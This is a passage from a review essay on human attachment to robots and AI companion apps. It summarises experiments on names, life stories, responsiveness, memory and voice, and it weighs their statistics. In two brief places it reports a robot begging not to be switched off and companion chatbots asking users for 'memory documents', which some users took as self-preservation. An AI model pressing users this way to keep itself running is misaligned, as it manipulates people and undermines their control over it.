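Some of the missing tests would be fairly cheap to run. Khan and Blagrove suggest testing for a secure base by giving people a very difficult or insoluble puzzle and recording how long they keep trying. Each participant's own agent would be absent, present but silent, or present and encouraging, and in a further condition a matched agent would replace it. If the bond provides security, people should persist longer with their own agent than without it, and a matched agent should not help. The silent condition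 makes more sense for a robot dog than for a chatbot, since a silent chatbot is only an open window on a screen. A study of companion apps would have to rely more on encouragement and would need an equally encouraging matched app.

### One scale or several kinds?

Rabb and colleagues would place both the woman and the man on a spectrum from weak to strong attachment. An attachment is strong when all four functions are present to a high degree, and weak when only some are present or all are slight.

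Rabb and colleagues break each of these functions into parts to judge how well a machine can provide it. A secure base can meet physical needs, provide knowledge, connect a person with other people and be dependably available. A safe haven can soothe physical or emotional distress. Both functions are stronger when the figure shares memories with the person and can learn about them and adapt. Of the robots Rabb and colleagues consider, the seal Paro comes closest to strong attachment, because it comforts people and brings them together. A Roomba is useful and always at home but offers little comfort. They place most of the relationships in the research towards the weak end of attachment.

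Rabb and colleagues, writing before the release of ChatGPT, doubted that robots could give lasting emotional comfort, partly because the robots' responses soon became predictable. Language agents have much less of this problem. On the same list of parts, a current companion app would do better than those robots on knowledge, emotional comfort and adapting to the person, and worse on physical needs and physical soothing. But this is only what Rabb and colleagues call potential attachment, meaning what a machine's abilities would allow, and they say researchers have to study people to establish actual attachment. De Freitas's comparison of apps with pets and celebrities is also mostly about potential attachment.

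Mitchell and Jeon also favour treating attachment as a spectrum. They reviewed 30 robot studies, selected from 3,772 records in a search for papers from 2009 to 2024 that mentioned human-robot attachment, bonds, rapport, friendship or companionship. Seventeen of the studies took place in laboratories, and only five lasted two months or longer. Some used established questionnaires, but these included measures of romantic love and of rapport in customer service. Khan and Blagrove report that Mitchell and Jeon concluded the instruments measured factors associated with attachment rather than attachment itself. Even so, Mitchell and Jeon worried that a strict definition would exclude the weaker ties that people more often have with robots.

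Khan and Blagrove agree that weaker ties deserve study but would give them separate names. They object that a single scale assumes the parts of a relationship rise and fall together. The people who give an adult security are not always the ones they are most intimate with. Similarly, any robot seal might calm one person, while another might refuse to part with her own AIBO even though it does little to calm her. The two could get the same score, but a replacement would satisfy only the first.

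This is a good reason to report each part separately. It does not yet show that bonds with machines come in distinct kinds, because the evidence that one part can occur without another comes mostly from research on humans and other animals. For robots, Khan and Blagrove cite the care-home study of Paro, which reported a bodily effect and did not test selectivity. They take this as a sign that one can occur without the other. But selectivity may have been present but unmeasured, and their own procedure distinguishes "not tested" from "not met".

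Questionnaires do not settle whether the bond is the same either. Kasturiratna and Hartanto (2026), in *Attachment to Artificial Intelligence*, developed an AI Attachment Scale in five studies with 1,259 people in Singapore and the United States. People who took it again gave similar answers, but this does not show that they would reject a substitute for their AI. The items also fell into three groups, so self-reported attachment may not reduce to one number.

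Others would avoid the argument by using a new term. *What is Digital Attachment?* proposes "Digital Attachment" for a sustained, emotionally invested bond with a digital entity that responds or seems to respond. The term may be convenient, but researchers would still have to find out whether people go to the entity for security and whether a different entity would serve them just as well.

### How companionship with an app develops

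One case suggests that a person can form a romantic bond with a language agent without looking for a companion. Tait (2026), in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners*, describes Vera, a 44-year-old woman who said she "didn't go in to set up an AI companion". She started using AI in 2023 for tasks such as calculating the calories in her dogs' food. In November 2025, she and Theodore, a customised version of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, confessed their love for each other.

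Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, propose a general sequence. A user first forms an idea of what sort of thing the agent is, then begins to feel that they and the agent are aware of each other. The user talks to it more and discloses more personal things, which deepens the relationship, much as it does between people. Lasting effects such as attachment or dependence follow. A survey of 303 AI companion users supported these links, but a single survey cannot establish the order of the steps.

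They then asked 110 of these users to talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first, the users saw it quite differently from their own companions, but from the third week, their views of the two began to converge. How they saw their own companion also strongly predicted how they saw the chatbot.

If a generic chatbot comes to resemble someone's companion after a few conversations, part of the bond may consist of expectations that the user can carry from one agent to another. This casts some doubt on the idea that each user is bonded to one irreplaceable partner. *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots* (Petrova, 2025) describes a study that points in a similar direction, in which researchers concluded that these bonds rest more on habit and trust than on deep emotional connection. However, users who rate two agents similarly may still not accept one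 in place of the other, just as a widow may see a new acquaintance as much like her late husband without regarding him as a replacement.

Hwang and colleagues also found that the strength of the psychological effect on users was most closely associated with how much users saw the agent as able to think, plan and act, how much they felt it was aware of them, and how actively they engaged with it.

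## Do names, life stories and signs of agency create the bond?

The survey by Hwang and colleagues cannot show whether seeing a mind in a machine leads to a bond or follows from one. An experiment can, by giving some people a machine with a name, a life story or signs of intelligence and giving others the same machine without these features.

These cues are supposed to work in two steps. When something appears to move or speak on its own, people tend to explain its behaviour by what it wants or thinks. *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) cites research in which even simple shapes on a screen looked alive if they avoided obstacles or seemed to pursue a goal. A name and a history then make the machine an individual instead of one unit of a product. For example, someone who meets two identical toy robots has no reason to favour either until she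 learns that one is named Frank and sometimes escapes from the laboratory.

The kind of mind people attribute to a robot may also affect whether they bond with it. Psychologists distinguish agency, the ability to plan, remember and act, from experience, the ability to feel things such as pain and joy. Research that Banks and Li (2026) review in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* found that people typically credit a robot with some agency but little experience, and a dog with the reverse. People who think something can feel are also more likely to think it can be harmed. People may therefore be impressed by a clever machine without caring what happens to it.

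On another view, people respond to machines out of social habit, without attributing a mind to them. Someone who says "please" to a voice assistant need not believe it has feelings. If habit is the whole explanation, telling people that a machine has a mind should make little difference. The habit may also be weakening. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes a 2023 replication by Heyselaar in which people no longer applied social rules to desktop computers, although participants in the 1990s had.

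### Robots with a name or a past

Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, asked 101 people to hit a small robot with a mallet and timed how long they hesitated. The robot was a Hexbug Nano, a toy that scuttles like an insect. Some people watched it move beforehand, while others saw it only at rest. About a third then read that the robot was called Frank, was friendly but easily distracted, liked the colour red and had recently played with some other bugs. Another third read that "this object" had been around the laboratory for months and had behaved oddly since getting out of the building the week before, and the rest read nothing about the robot.

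People hesitated for an average of 5.4 seconds before hitting Frank and 6.1 seconds before hitting the unnamed object with a past, compared with 3.5 seconds if they had read no story. Hesitation did not differ significantly between the two stories, so a story can lengthen hesitation without giving the robot a name or a personality. The effect of a name alone remains unclear, because Frank's name came with a character and a past.

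The effect was modest. The published statistics imply that about 60% of the time, a person who had read either story would hesitate longer than a person who had read neither, where 50% would mean no effect. Movement made no significant difference overall, although it is central to the proposed mechanism, but it did seem to change the stories' effect. When the robot was still, people hesitated for an average of 6.5 seconds with a story and 2.6 seconds without one. When it moved, the averages were 5.1 and 4.4 seconds, which is not a significant difference. Darling and colleagues suggest that some people disliked the insect-like movement, or that the toy's simple behaviour fell short of what the stories had led people to expect.

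People might also hesitate because a robot seems expensive or the instruction is strange. The best evidence that they hesitate out of sympathy is that people who scored high on empathic concern, a tendency to feel compassion for others, hesitated for 6.4 seconds, while low scorers hesitated for 3.6. With still robots, empathic concern went with longer hesitation among people who had read a story (a correlation of 0.37) but not among those who had read nothing (−0.12). Reading anything may slow people down, so it would have been useful to give the comparison group a dull text about the robot.

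A few seconds of sympathy for a toy is much less than a bond, and participants in this experiment had no chance to prefer one Hexbug to another. A life story is only words, so it could also work for a language agent, but the result for moving robots is a reason to doubt this. If a story matters less once people can see what the machine does, it may matter little for a chatbot, because people see how it behaves in every reply.

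### Does the name come before the bond?

Outside the laboratory, owners usually choose a robot's name themselves, and they may do so because they have already grown fond of it. Darling and colleagues note that people often give human names to robots they become attached to, and take this as a reason to think that names might increase empathy. The many named Roombas fit either explanation. Carpenter's bomb-disposal teams are more informative because they named robots partly for fun and still called them tools, so naming a machine does not reliably create a bond with it.

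Naming a language agent may be both a result and a cause of seeing it as somebody. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, treats naming as one of the relationship milestones that shape how much agency people see in the companion. Some participants specified their companion's traits from the start, while others preferred to discover its character gradually. Someone who discovers it gradually might choose a name because the companion has begun to seem like somebody, and the name might then strengthen that impression.

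Borges and Gill describe how people responded to an agent they had not named. Borges built the agent, Liv, on Anthropic's model Claude, gave it an avatar, a phone number and a personality based on his own humour, and added it to group chats with his friends for two months. One friend was hurt that Liv had not reacted to a photograph of her baby. She had not built or named Liv, so the effort of creating it could not explain her reaction. But Liv was also a member of the group and normally answered messages. Borges and Gill argue that an agent's place among a person's contacts now matters more than the name on the screen. Their evidence is a first-person account supported by twelve interviews, and they leave controlled tests to future work.

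Researchers could fairly easily settle whether naming creates a selective bond. They could randomly assign new owners to choose a name, receive a name or use a serial number, then offer all of them an identical replacement a few months later. If naming does create the bond, owners of named machines should refuse the replacement more often than owners who use serial numbers. None of the studies described here did this with robots or language agents.

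### Names and personas for chatbots

The largest experiment on humanlike chatbots tested a name only as one of several features. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 2,400 people in six countries chat for about four minutes with a version of GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food. One group's chatbot had a local first name (Alex in English), a human emoji, an informal style and replies that varied in speed and length. A second group's chatbot was warmer, with more empathy and more follow-up questions. A third group's chatbot had both sets of features, and a fourth group's was plain, with a robot emoji.

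The design with the name raised ratings by 0.20 points over the plain chatbot on a five-point scale from machinelike to humanlike, the warmer manner by 0.18 and the combination by 0.39. People also wrote somewhat more messages to the most humanlike version. They did not rate it as more conscious or intelligent, and in a game with real stakes they trusted it with no more points than the plain one. A chatbot can evidently seem more human without seeming to have more of a mind. This fits the account based on social habit rather better than the one based on attributing minds.

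Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also asked whether people saw the chatbot as a friend, perhaps their closest measure of a bond. The humanlike versions made Brazilians more likely to see it as a friend. In Japan, the version with a name but without the extra warmth made people less likely to. Each version had only about 100 users per country, and the researchers treat the national results as exploratory. Still, the Japanese result doesn't fit the expectation that a country where owners hold funerals for AIBO robots would also welcome humanlike chatbots.

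Earlier experiments also combined the name with other features. Borges and Gill summarise a 2018 experiment by Araujo, in which a customer-service chatbot called Jamie, with an informal style, gave people a stronger sense of social presence than one with a machinelike name and a formal style. Stronger social presence was associated with a stronger emotional connection to the company, not to Jamie. Borges and Gill also report that Seeger and colleagues (2021) found that signals such as emoticons and delayed replies made a chatbot seem less human on their own, but more human when it also had a human identity or a human way of talking. The effect of a name may also depend on the features it is combined with.

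The effect of a name therefore carries over only partly to language agents. As part of a humanlike design, a name makes a chatbot seem a little more human and may prompt people to write more, but these experiments do not show that it makes anyone attached to the chatbot. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also did not vary a life story like Frank's, so for language agents the effect of a story is still a guess based on research with robots.

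### Robots that seem intelligent

In the *Daisy, Daisy* experiment, 49 people each played the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with iCat, a talking robot with a movable face. Bartneck and colleagues varied whether the robot's suggestions were good or poor, and whether it asked politely to make a suggestion or disagreeably insisted on its turn. Participants knew in advance that they would have to switch the robot off with a dial, and that this would permanently erase its memory and personality. The researchers analysed results from 38 people, excluding the rest because of a software error and other irregularities.

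| Average time to switch the robot off | Disagreeable | Agreeable |
|---|---|---|
| Poor suggestions | 11.8 seconds | 17.7 seconds |
| Good suggestions | 15.3 seconds | 34.5 seconds |

Intelligence and agreeableness both had significant effects. Based on the published statistics, partial eta squared was about 0.11 for intelligence and 0.16 for agreeableness. This is the share of the variation that one factor explains after setting aside what the others explain. Researchers usually call 0.06 a medium effect and 0.14 a large one. But only eight people had the intelligent, agreeable robot, and their times varied so much that one or two slow people could explain much of the difference. The robot also begged to stay on in every condition, so the results may not apply to robots that say nothing.

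Bartneck and colleagues conclude that people perceived the intelligent robot as more alive. People may also have hesitated out of politeness, to let a courteous partner finish its sentence. Enjoyment is a less likely explanation, because people rated the game higher when the robot played badly. Everyone switched the robot off in the end, so whatever held them back was not strong.

The same laboratory ran a cruder test in *To kill a mockingbird robot* (Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues, 2007), in which 25 students each spent three minutes guiding a small crawling robot with a torch. One version followed the light well, while the other wandered because one of its two light sensors had been turned down. The experimenter then told the student that the robot had not evolved enough intelligence and had to be killed before it passed on its genes, and handed over a hammer. Students hit the wandering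 robot 9.6 times on average and the robot that followed the light 3.4 times (partial eta squared of about 0.18).

The number of blows is hard to interpret because the students had to keep hitting the robot until it stopped moving, so one hard blow could have the same effect as ten timid ones. The researchers point out that a student who thought the robot was alive might have killed it quickly out of mercy, and that a robot that works well may seem too expensive to smash. The students did not damage one version of the robot significantly more than the other. The camera also failed to record sound, so the researchers lost what would have been the most useful measure of hesitation.

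An earlier experiment suggests that people's reluctance to hurt robots is quite limited. *Robot Abuse* (Bartneck, Rosalia and colleagues, 2005) reports a repeat of Stanley Milgram's obedience study in which the experimenter told participants to give electric shocks to a robot learner instead of a human one. Every participant went up to the highest voltage, compared with the 40% that the paper cites for Milgram's human learner.

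People probably notice and respond to apparent intelligence in language agents, as they do in robots. But it can't explain much about who bonds with which agent. The intelligent robots in these experiments could follow a torch or play a board game, and every current chatbot can do far more. If intelligence were the main cause, people should feel about as close to ChatGPT as to Replika, but in De Freitas's surveys they did not.

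### Initiative, disagreement and talk of feelings

A robot can show initiative by crossing the room, and a language agent can do so by speaking unprompted. *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025) varied how readily AI participants joined a conversation. People gave the most talkative version, the "Non-stop Chatter", a median of 6 for social presence, significantly higher than the 5.5 they gave a more selective version. Initiative therefore seems to increase social presence in language agents too, although the more proactive version also talked more, which may explain the result. Greater social presence may not make people want to return to an agent, since some found a persona overwhelming because it ignored the natural pauses in conversation.

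Disagreement may be a better sign of agency than talkativeness, because an agent that only reflects the user's views gives no evidence of having its own. Participants in *Large Language Lovers* saw more agency in companions that expressed different opinions. Some companions asked for "memory documents" (records of the relationship), which their users took as a sign of an instinct for self-preservation. Users who knew more about the technology tended to attribute such behaviour to patterns in the training data. These accounts come from people who already had companions, so they cannot show that disagreement or such requests made anyone more attached.

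Language agents also talk about themselves in ways that few robots can. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in conversations between GPT-4o and simulated users, the most common behaviour of this kind was trying to build a relationship, followed by talk of internal states such as feelings. The counts show that users encounter this cue often, but they don't measure its effect. The experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues didn't test that effect either, because they instructed all their chatbots not to claim emotions or a body. We therefore still don't know whether first-person talk of feelings strengthens a bond, even though it is probably the cue that most separates companion apps from the robots in these experiments.

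### Believing that the agent has a mind

Researchers can also change what people believe about an agent without changing its behaviour. *From robots to chatbots* (Łukasik and Gut, 2025) describes an experiment with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. People made more generous offers to AI opponents they saw as having emotions and intentions. This is some evidence that a belief about a machine's mind can change behaviour towards it, although generosity in a game is not the same as a bond.

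Banks and Li tried something similar with a companion app. They had 46 people, only two of whom regularly used an AI companion, chat for 15 minutes with a Replika character called Jackie. Half had first read that Jackie had a "deep mind and emotion", and half that Jackie was a program with no mind or emotion. Afterwards, they rated Jackie's potential as a companion on two dimensions. Those who had read that Jackie had a mind gave significantly higher ratings for the potential to feel in tune with Jackie, though both groups' averages were below the midpoint of the scale. The description had no significant effect on whether people thought Jackie could inspire or improve them.

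This is direct but weak evidence that a belief about a mind can affect how people judge a companion. Banks and Li checked whether the descriptions had changed how people saw Jackie. Some differences were in the expected direction, but none was statistically significant. The description with a mind also promised a warm personality and meaningful social connection, so people may have responded to the promise of warmth. People who already thought AI could feel were more likely to expect to feel in tune with Jackie, and those who already thought AI could plan and reason were more likely to expect to benefit from the companion.

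In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the reported effect on their relationships. But within the Replika group, people who wanted more company at the start saw the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported a larger effect on their social lives, usually a positive one.

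Guingrich and Graziano tested this chain with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third. The estimate was 0.54 for the step from wanting company to anthropomorphism and 0.30 for the step from anthropomorphism to social effects. The product of the two, the indirect effect, was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.33), or about 57% of the total link between wanting company and reporting social effects.

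The analysis is weaker evidence than an experiment on anthropomorphism would be, because people were randomly assigned to talk to Replika but not to see it as humanlike. People who found the chats helpful may have come to see the chatbot as more human as a result, or enthusiasm about AI may have raised both ratings. The word games give some reason to suspect an explanation of this kind. People who anthropomorphised the games also reported larger social effects from them, and the estimate for that step was 0.31, almost the same as for Replika. Some people may give high ratings to whatever they have spent three weeks doing.

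A proper test of the chain would randomly assign people to a more or less humanlike version of the same companion for several weeks. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues randomly assigned the design, but only for a conversation of a few minutes. Guingrich and Graziano measured effects on people's relationships with one another, not their bond with Replika. They cite a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues in which people who saw a chatbot as more humanlike also reported more attachment to it. This finding is more relevant, but it is again only a correlation.

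Four weeks after the study ended, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had carried on. Only 14 of the 65 who replied from the Replika group had, compared with 40 of the 65 from the word-game group. The Replika users had not sought a companion, and the researchers had paid them to use one. But most of them stopped when the payments ended, even after three weeks with an app that offers a named character and personal conversation.

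## Do a voice and attentive replies strengthen the bond?

Most people in Guingrich and Graziano's trial stopped using Replika despite its attentive replies, so such replies are not enough to keep everyone using it. They might still strengthen a bond in people who want one, and psychologists have better reason to expect this from attentive replies than from a name or a life story.

In research on close relationships, a partner is responsive if the other person feels understood, validated and cared for. To count as responsive, a machine only needs to reply or move in ways that depend on what the person has just expressed and that seem to show understanding and care. Birnbaum, Mizrahi and colleagues (2016), in *What robots can teach us about intimacy*, argue that responsiveness is central to attachment because a caregiver who responds to distress becomes both a safe haven and a secure base.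 If responsive machines have the same effect, people should want one nearby when they are stressed and should feel more capable after talking to it.

### A robot that nods

Birnbaum and colleagues tested both predictions with Travis, a faceless desktop robot 28 centimetres tall and only vaguely like a creature. They told 102 Israeli students that the experiment was a trial of a new speech-comprehension algorithm and asked each student to tell the robot, in three parts, about a current problem such as a quarrel or money trouble. In fact, a hidden operator watched on camera and controlled the robot. With some students, chosen at random, Travis faced the student, swayed gently, nodded as they spoke and displayed a sympathetic sentence on a tablet after each part, such as "I completely understand what you have been through". With the others, it kept still and only asked them to continue.

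In a second experiment, 74 single students told Travis about a recent date that had made them feel attractive. Each student then spent two minutes on camera introducing themselves to potential partners, which the researchers intended to be stressful, and rated how attractive they would seem to someone watching.

| Average rating | First experiment: responsive / unresponsive | Second experiment: responsive / unresponsive |
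|---|---|---|
| How responsive the robot seemed (1–5) | 3.23 / 1.89 | 3.50 / 2.16 |
| How sociable the robot seemed (1–7) | 4.45 / 3.10 | 4.26 / 3.06 |
| Leaning in, smiling and eye contact, rated by judges (1–5) | 3.14 / 2.62 | 2.81 / 2.01 |
| Wanting the robot's company when alone or under stress (1–5) | 2.20 / 1.79 | Not measured |
| Seeing oneself as an attractive partner (1–5) | Not measured | 3.50 / 3.06 |

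All of these differences are statistically significant, but they vary a lot in size. In the first experiment, a few nods and stock phrases raised the robot's apparent responsiveness by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. The effect on wanting the robot's company was only 0.41 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.80), and even students who had met the responsive robot answered well below the midpoint of the scale on average. Saying that one would like a robot at the dentist's is also not the same as turning to it in distress. The students who leaned towards Travis were hardly more likely than others to want its company (a correlation of 0.09), although one might expect two signs of the same bond to be correlated.

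The second experiment comes closest of the robot studies described so far to testing for a secure base, because it measured how people felt about themselves in a difficult task after the robot had responded to them. The effect was moderate (0.59 standard deviations). In a mediation analysis, the robot's perceived responsiveness accounted for 0.33 of the 0.44-point difference (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.65).

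But there are simpler explanations than a secure base. The responsive robot had just congratulated students on a successful date, which might by itself have made them feel more attractive. Birnbaum and colleagues compare the unresponsive robot's behaviour to giving someone "the cold shoulder", so the difference may have arisen because that robot lowered students' confidence, not because the responsive one raised it. The study had no group that skipped the conversation, so it can't separate the two. Only the responsive robot moved, so some of its appeal may also have come from seeming alive. A robot that nodded at random moments would have been a useful comparison.

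The robot's replies appeared as text on a screen, much as a chatbot's do, and a language model can now write such replies without a hidden operator. This part of the robot's responsiveness should carry over easily to language agents. Its nodding and swaying don't carry over, and we can't tell from the experiments how much of the effect came from the replies and how much from the movements.

### Ten conversations over five weeks

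A bond takes more than one half-hour session to form. In *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots*, Laban, Morrison and colleagues (2025) had informal caregivers talk to Pepper, a humanoid robot, about everyday topics ten times over five weeks. Informal caregivers look after a friend or relative without pay and often have little time for company. Over time, the participants told the robot more about themselves, came to see it as more social and competent, and found it more comforting. They also reported less loneliness and stress, and their mood improved after the conversations. By the end, they were more accepting of their role as caregivers and blamed other people less. An earlier experiment by the same group found similar changes in disclosure, mood and loneliness among people who were not caregivers.

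Participants in both experiments met Pepper online and saw it over video, which puts these studies somewhere between research on robots and research on chatbots. Pepper has a face, a voice and gestures, which a text chatbot lacks. But nobody could touch it or share a room with it, and a robot on a screen is not so different from an app with an animated figure. If the conversations did help, they helped without physical presence, and an app might help in the same way. (Comparisons of a robot with a chatbot that runs the same model are a better test of what the body adds.)

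It is less clear that Pepper's responsiveness helped. Its side of the conversations was scripted, according to a later paper from the same group. Laban and colleagues also describe a way talking could help almost regardless of the reply. Putting a feeling into words can make it less intense, and people benefit from writing about their experiences even when nobody answers. But they also cite two studies in which people in a bad mood gained more from telling a robot about it than from writing in a journal or on social media, so some kind of listener may add to the benefit.

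Everyone in the caregiver study talked to the robot, Pepper, so the study can't rule out that the caregivers would have felt better anyway, or that ten appointments to reflect on their lives would have helped as much without the robot.

The later paper, Laban, Chiang and Gunes (2025), *What People Share With a Robot When Feeling Lonely and Stressed*, describes a robot that could respond to what people said. Twenty-one students had five sessions with QTrobot, which used the language model GPT-3.5 to help them reinterpret emotional experiences. Their loneliness fell by about 0.15 points per session on a seven-point scale, and their stress by 0.06. This study also had no comparison group. The results look more precise than they are because the analysis counts 753 observations, although each student filled in the questionnaires only twice, after the first and last sessions.

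Students who talked to QTrobot about friendship and shared experiences tended to be lonelier than those who talked about personal development or academic plans. People who confide in a machine about friendship may therefore be missing it elsewhere, and a researcher who measures a bond by counting personal disclosures could end up measuring loneliness instead.

*Say what you want, I'm not listening!* describes a robot at the opposite extreme, which held conversations meant to prompt reflection but did not process anything the user said. Fourteen people aged 66 to 88, all living alone, kept it for 48 hours and used it about seven times each, for three or four minutes at a time. Afterwards, they rated robots lower for social presence, trusted robots' advice less and felt more discomfort, although their anxiety about robots fell slightly. These results fit the idea that replies have to depend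 on what the person says. But nobody tried a version that listened, and none of the participants had used a robot before, so any first robot might have disappointed them. By contrast, the people who talked to the scripted Pepper warmed to it over five weeks.

### Feeling heard by a chatbot

Evidence that responsiveness matters is stronger for language agents, because researchers have compared talking to them with other ways of spending the same few minutes. In the loneliness experiments by De Freitas and his colleagues, an AI companion helped more than a journal or a task-based assistant. People could put their feelings into words in the journal but got no reply, while the assistant replied without sympathy. De Freitas reports that users' sense of being heard explained the relief better than the chatbot's conversational skill did.

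Over a week of daily use, people felt less lonely after each session, but the relief was short-lived and did not build up from one session to the next. This gives a lonely person a reason to come back every day, whether or not a bond has formed.

*The impact of encouraging utterances by a human partner* summarises a longer experiment, in which 296 first-year university students took part for two weeks. Those who texted with a chatbot improved less in both loneliness and positive feelings than those who texted with a fellow student. The researchers had designed the chatbot to be highly supportive, so a lack of sympathetic replies is unlikely to explain the difference. De Freitas suggests that a peer may offer something the chatbot can't, such as an introduction to other people.

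This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that a chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as a stranger did. A stranger in a single online conversation can offer little except replies, which a chatbot can match, but a fellow student you text every day for two weeks might become a friend. The chatbot may have had no memory of earlier sessions, so the trial doesn't show how a companion app with a good memory would compare.

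Whether people feel heard also depends on which kind of partner they wanted. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a significant emotional experience from the past month and choose whether to share it with an AI or another participant. They then assigned partners at random regardless of the choice, told each person which kind of partner they had, and let the two exchange messages for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Human and AI partners received the same instruction to be supportive and empathetic. The analysis covers 944 people who shared an experience.

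Among people who had asked for an AI, those who got one rated their partner's empathy 0.72 points higher than those who got a human. People who had wanted a human but got an AI did not rate it significantly more empathetic than people rated the human listeners. Shi and colleagues also had a language model score the AI's messages. It rated them equally empathetic whether or not the person had wanted an AI, so replies of the same quality evidently comfort some people more than others.

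This makes it risky to generalise from people who use companion apps. They have chosen to talk to an AI, so they are the most likely to find its replies comforting.

Experience can change these preferences, however. After five minutes with the AI, people who had wanted a human rated its emotional support about as highly as those who had wanted an AI had rated it beforehand. Of the people who had talked to the AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues asked immediately after the conversation, and the human alternative was a stranger, so these figures don't show that the preference lasts or that anyone would choose an AI over a friend.

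### Turkle's objection

Sherry Turkle, an MIT sociologist who has studied people's relationships with robots for decades, objects that a machine's responsiveness is only pretended empathy. A chatbot can tell a widow that it understands her loss, and from a person those words would be a sign of understanding, but the chatbot has never lost anyone. Turkle worries that people who get used to pretended empathy will come to expect less of one another.

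The usual reply is that users know this and still feel heard. Participants in the experiments by Shi and colleagues knew whether they were talking to an AI, and many of them rated it highly. Some of the heavy users whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed felt deep ties to a chatbot that they did not believe to be sentient. Birnbaum and colleagues cite Turkle's own work for the observation that people will often overlook a robot's mechanical side and play along with the idea that it is a sentient creature. Playing along is not the same as being fooled, just as a reader who cries over a novel has not mistaken it for a biography. (The students who met Travis are no help in settling the matter, because they believed that software was listening to them when in fact a person was.)

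Knowing that the partner is a machine seems to weaken the effect of an attentive reply without removing it. Shi and colleagues review several studies in which people found a message less empathetic when the researchers labelled it as written by an AI.

This reply addresses the charge of deception, but Turkle's objection applies even when nobody is deceived. Someone can know that a chatbot feels nothing and still come to prefer it to people who would have done them more good. The two-week trial gives this worry some support, since the students who texted with a peer ended up better off. But a caregiver who can't leave the house in the evening may have no attentive friend to text, so the fair comparison for them is between talking to a chatbot and talking to nobody.

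The objection is also about whether the bond is worth having, not whether it exists. On Ainsworth's account, a person could be attached to a machine whose empathy is entirely fake.

### Memory and personal detail

Memory extends an agent's responsiveness beyond a single conversation. For example, if a user mentions on Monday that she has a job interview, a companion app might follow up on Friday. Personalisation does something similar when an agent adapts its replies to what it has learned about someone's tastes or worries.

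*Perceived human-robot relational structures* describes the best-known experiment, a month-long study from 2005 in which Bickmore and Picard had people interact daily with an on-screen agent. One version of the agent showed empathy and remembered personal details, while the other kept to its task. People trusted the first version more and were more willing to keep using it. The two versions differed in several ways, so the study can't show how much of this was due to memory.

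Trust and disclosure may also grow with time. *The impact of encouraging utterances* cites a 12-week study of 25 Replika users in which both increased as the relationship developed. Disclosure to Pepper similarly increased over five weeks. People tell a partner more as they come to trust it, and an agent with a memory can then refer back to more of what they said, which may in turn increase their trust. A robot without a memory can't do this, which is one reason to expect conversation to produce a stronger bond with a language agent than with most robots people have kept at home.

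But memory may also make people more guarded. Laban, Chiang and Gunes suggest that a robot that adapts closely to its user may seem less confidential, which could change how much the conversation helps. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, people on average expected an AI to be slightly more confidential than a human stranger, but those who preferred a human expected the opposite. When an app brings up an old confession, one user might find it attentive, while another might worry that somebody else could read what the app has stored.

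None of this shows that memory makes a bond selective. To test this, researchers could randomly assign new users of the same app to a version that remembers them or one that does not, and later offer each user a different companion given the same history. If people with the remembering version readily accepted the substitute, they would have valued being remembered more than that particular companion.

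### What a voice adds

People can bond with robots that do not talk, but it is harder to say what a voice adds, because robots that speak tend to differ in other ways from the systems researchers compare them with. In a 2010 study cited by Birnbaum and colleagues, adults found a social robot more empathetic and trustworthy than a text-based assistant and talked to it more conversationally. But the robot also took turns and showed emotional expressions, so its voice may have contributed little to these differences.

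A voice could even weaken a bond. Birnbaum and colleagues had Travis reply in text because they thought a robotic voice might put people off. An experiment on voice alone would need the same robot to give the same replies, either aloud or on its tablet. It would also need both a mechanical and a natural voice, because current language agents sound far more human than most robots in the older research.

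The comparison is easier to make with a language agent, since a company can offer the same chatbot in text or in speech. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such experiment. A team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults in the United States to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and the participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it.

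The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging, expressive voice. They also randomly assigned the kind of conversation. One group received a personal prompt each day, such as a request for help reflecting on what they were most grateful for. Another received impersonal prompts, such as whether remote work makes companies more productive, and a third could talk about anything. The nine combinations averaged 109 people each. The main outcomes were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

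In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT team first reported the results in *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT*. The paper found that voice was associated with better well-being when people used it briefly and with worse outcomes when they used it for long periods each day. The engaging voice was no more harmful than the neutral voice or text. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but, at moderate levels of use, with less dependence and less problematic use. Impersonal conversations tended to increase dependence, especially among heavy users.

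In their October 2025 revision of the paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effect of the assigned conditions. But people who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, whichever group they were in.

| Comparison | Who decided which people were in which group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text, neutral voice or engaging voice | The researchers, at random | No significant effect in the revised analysis |
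| Personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations | The researchers, at random | No significant effect in the revised analysis |
| More or less use each day | The participants themselves | More use went with worse outcomes |
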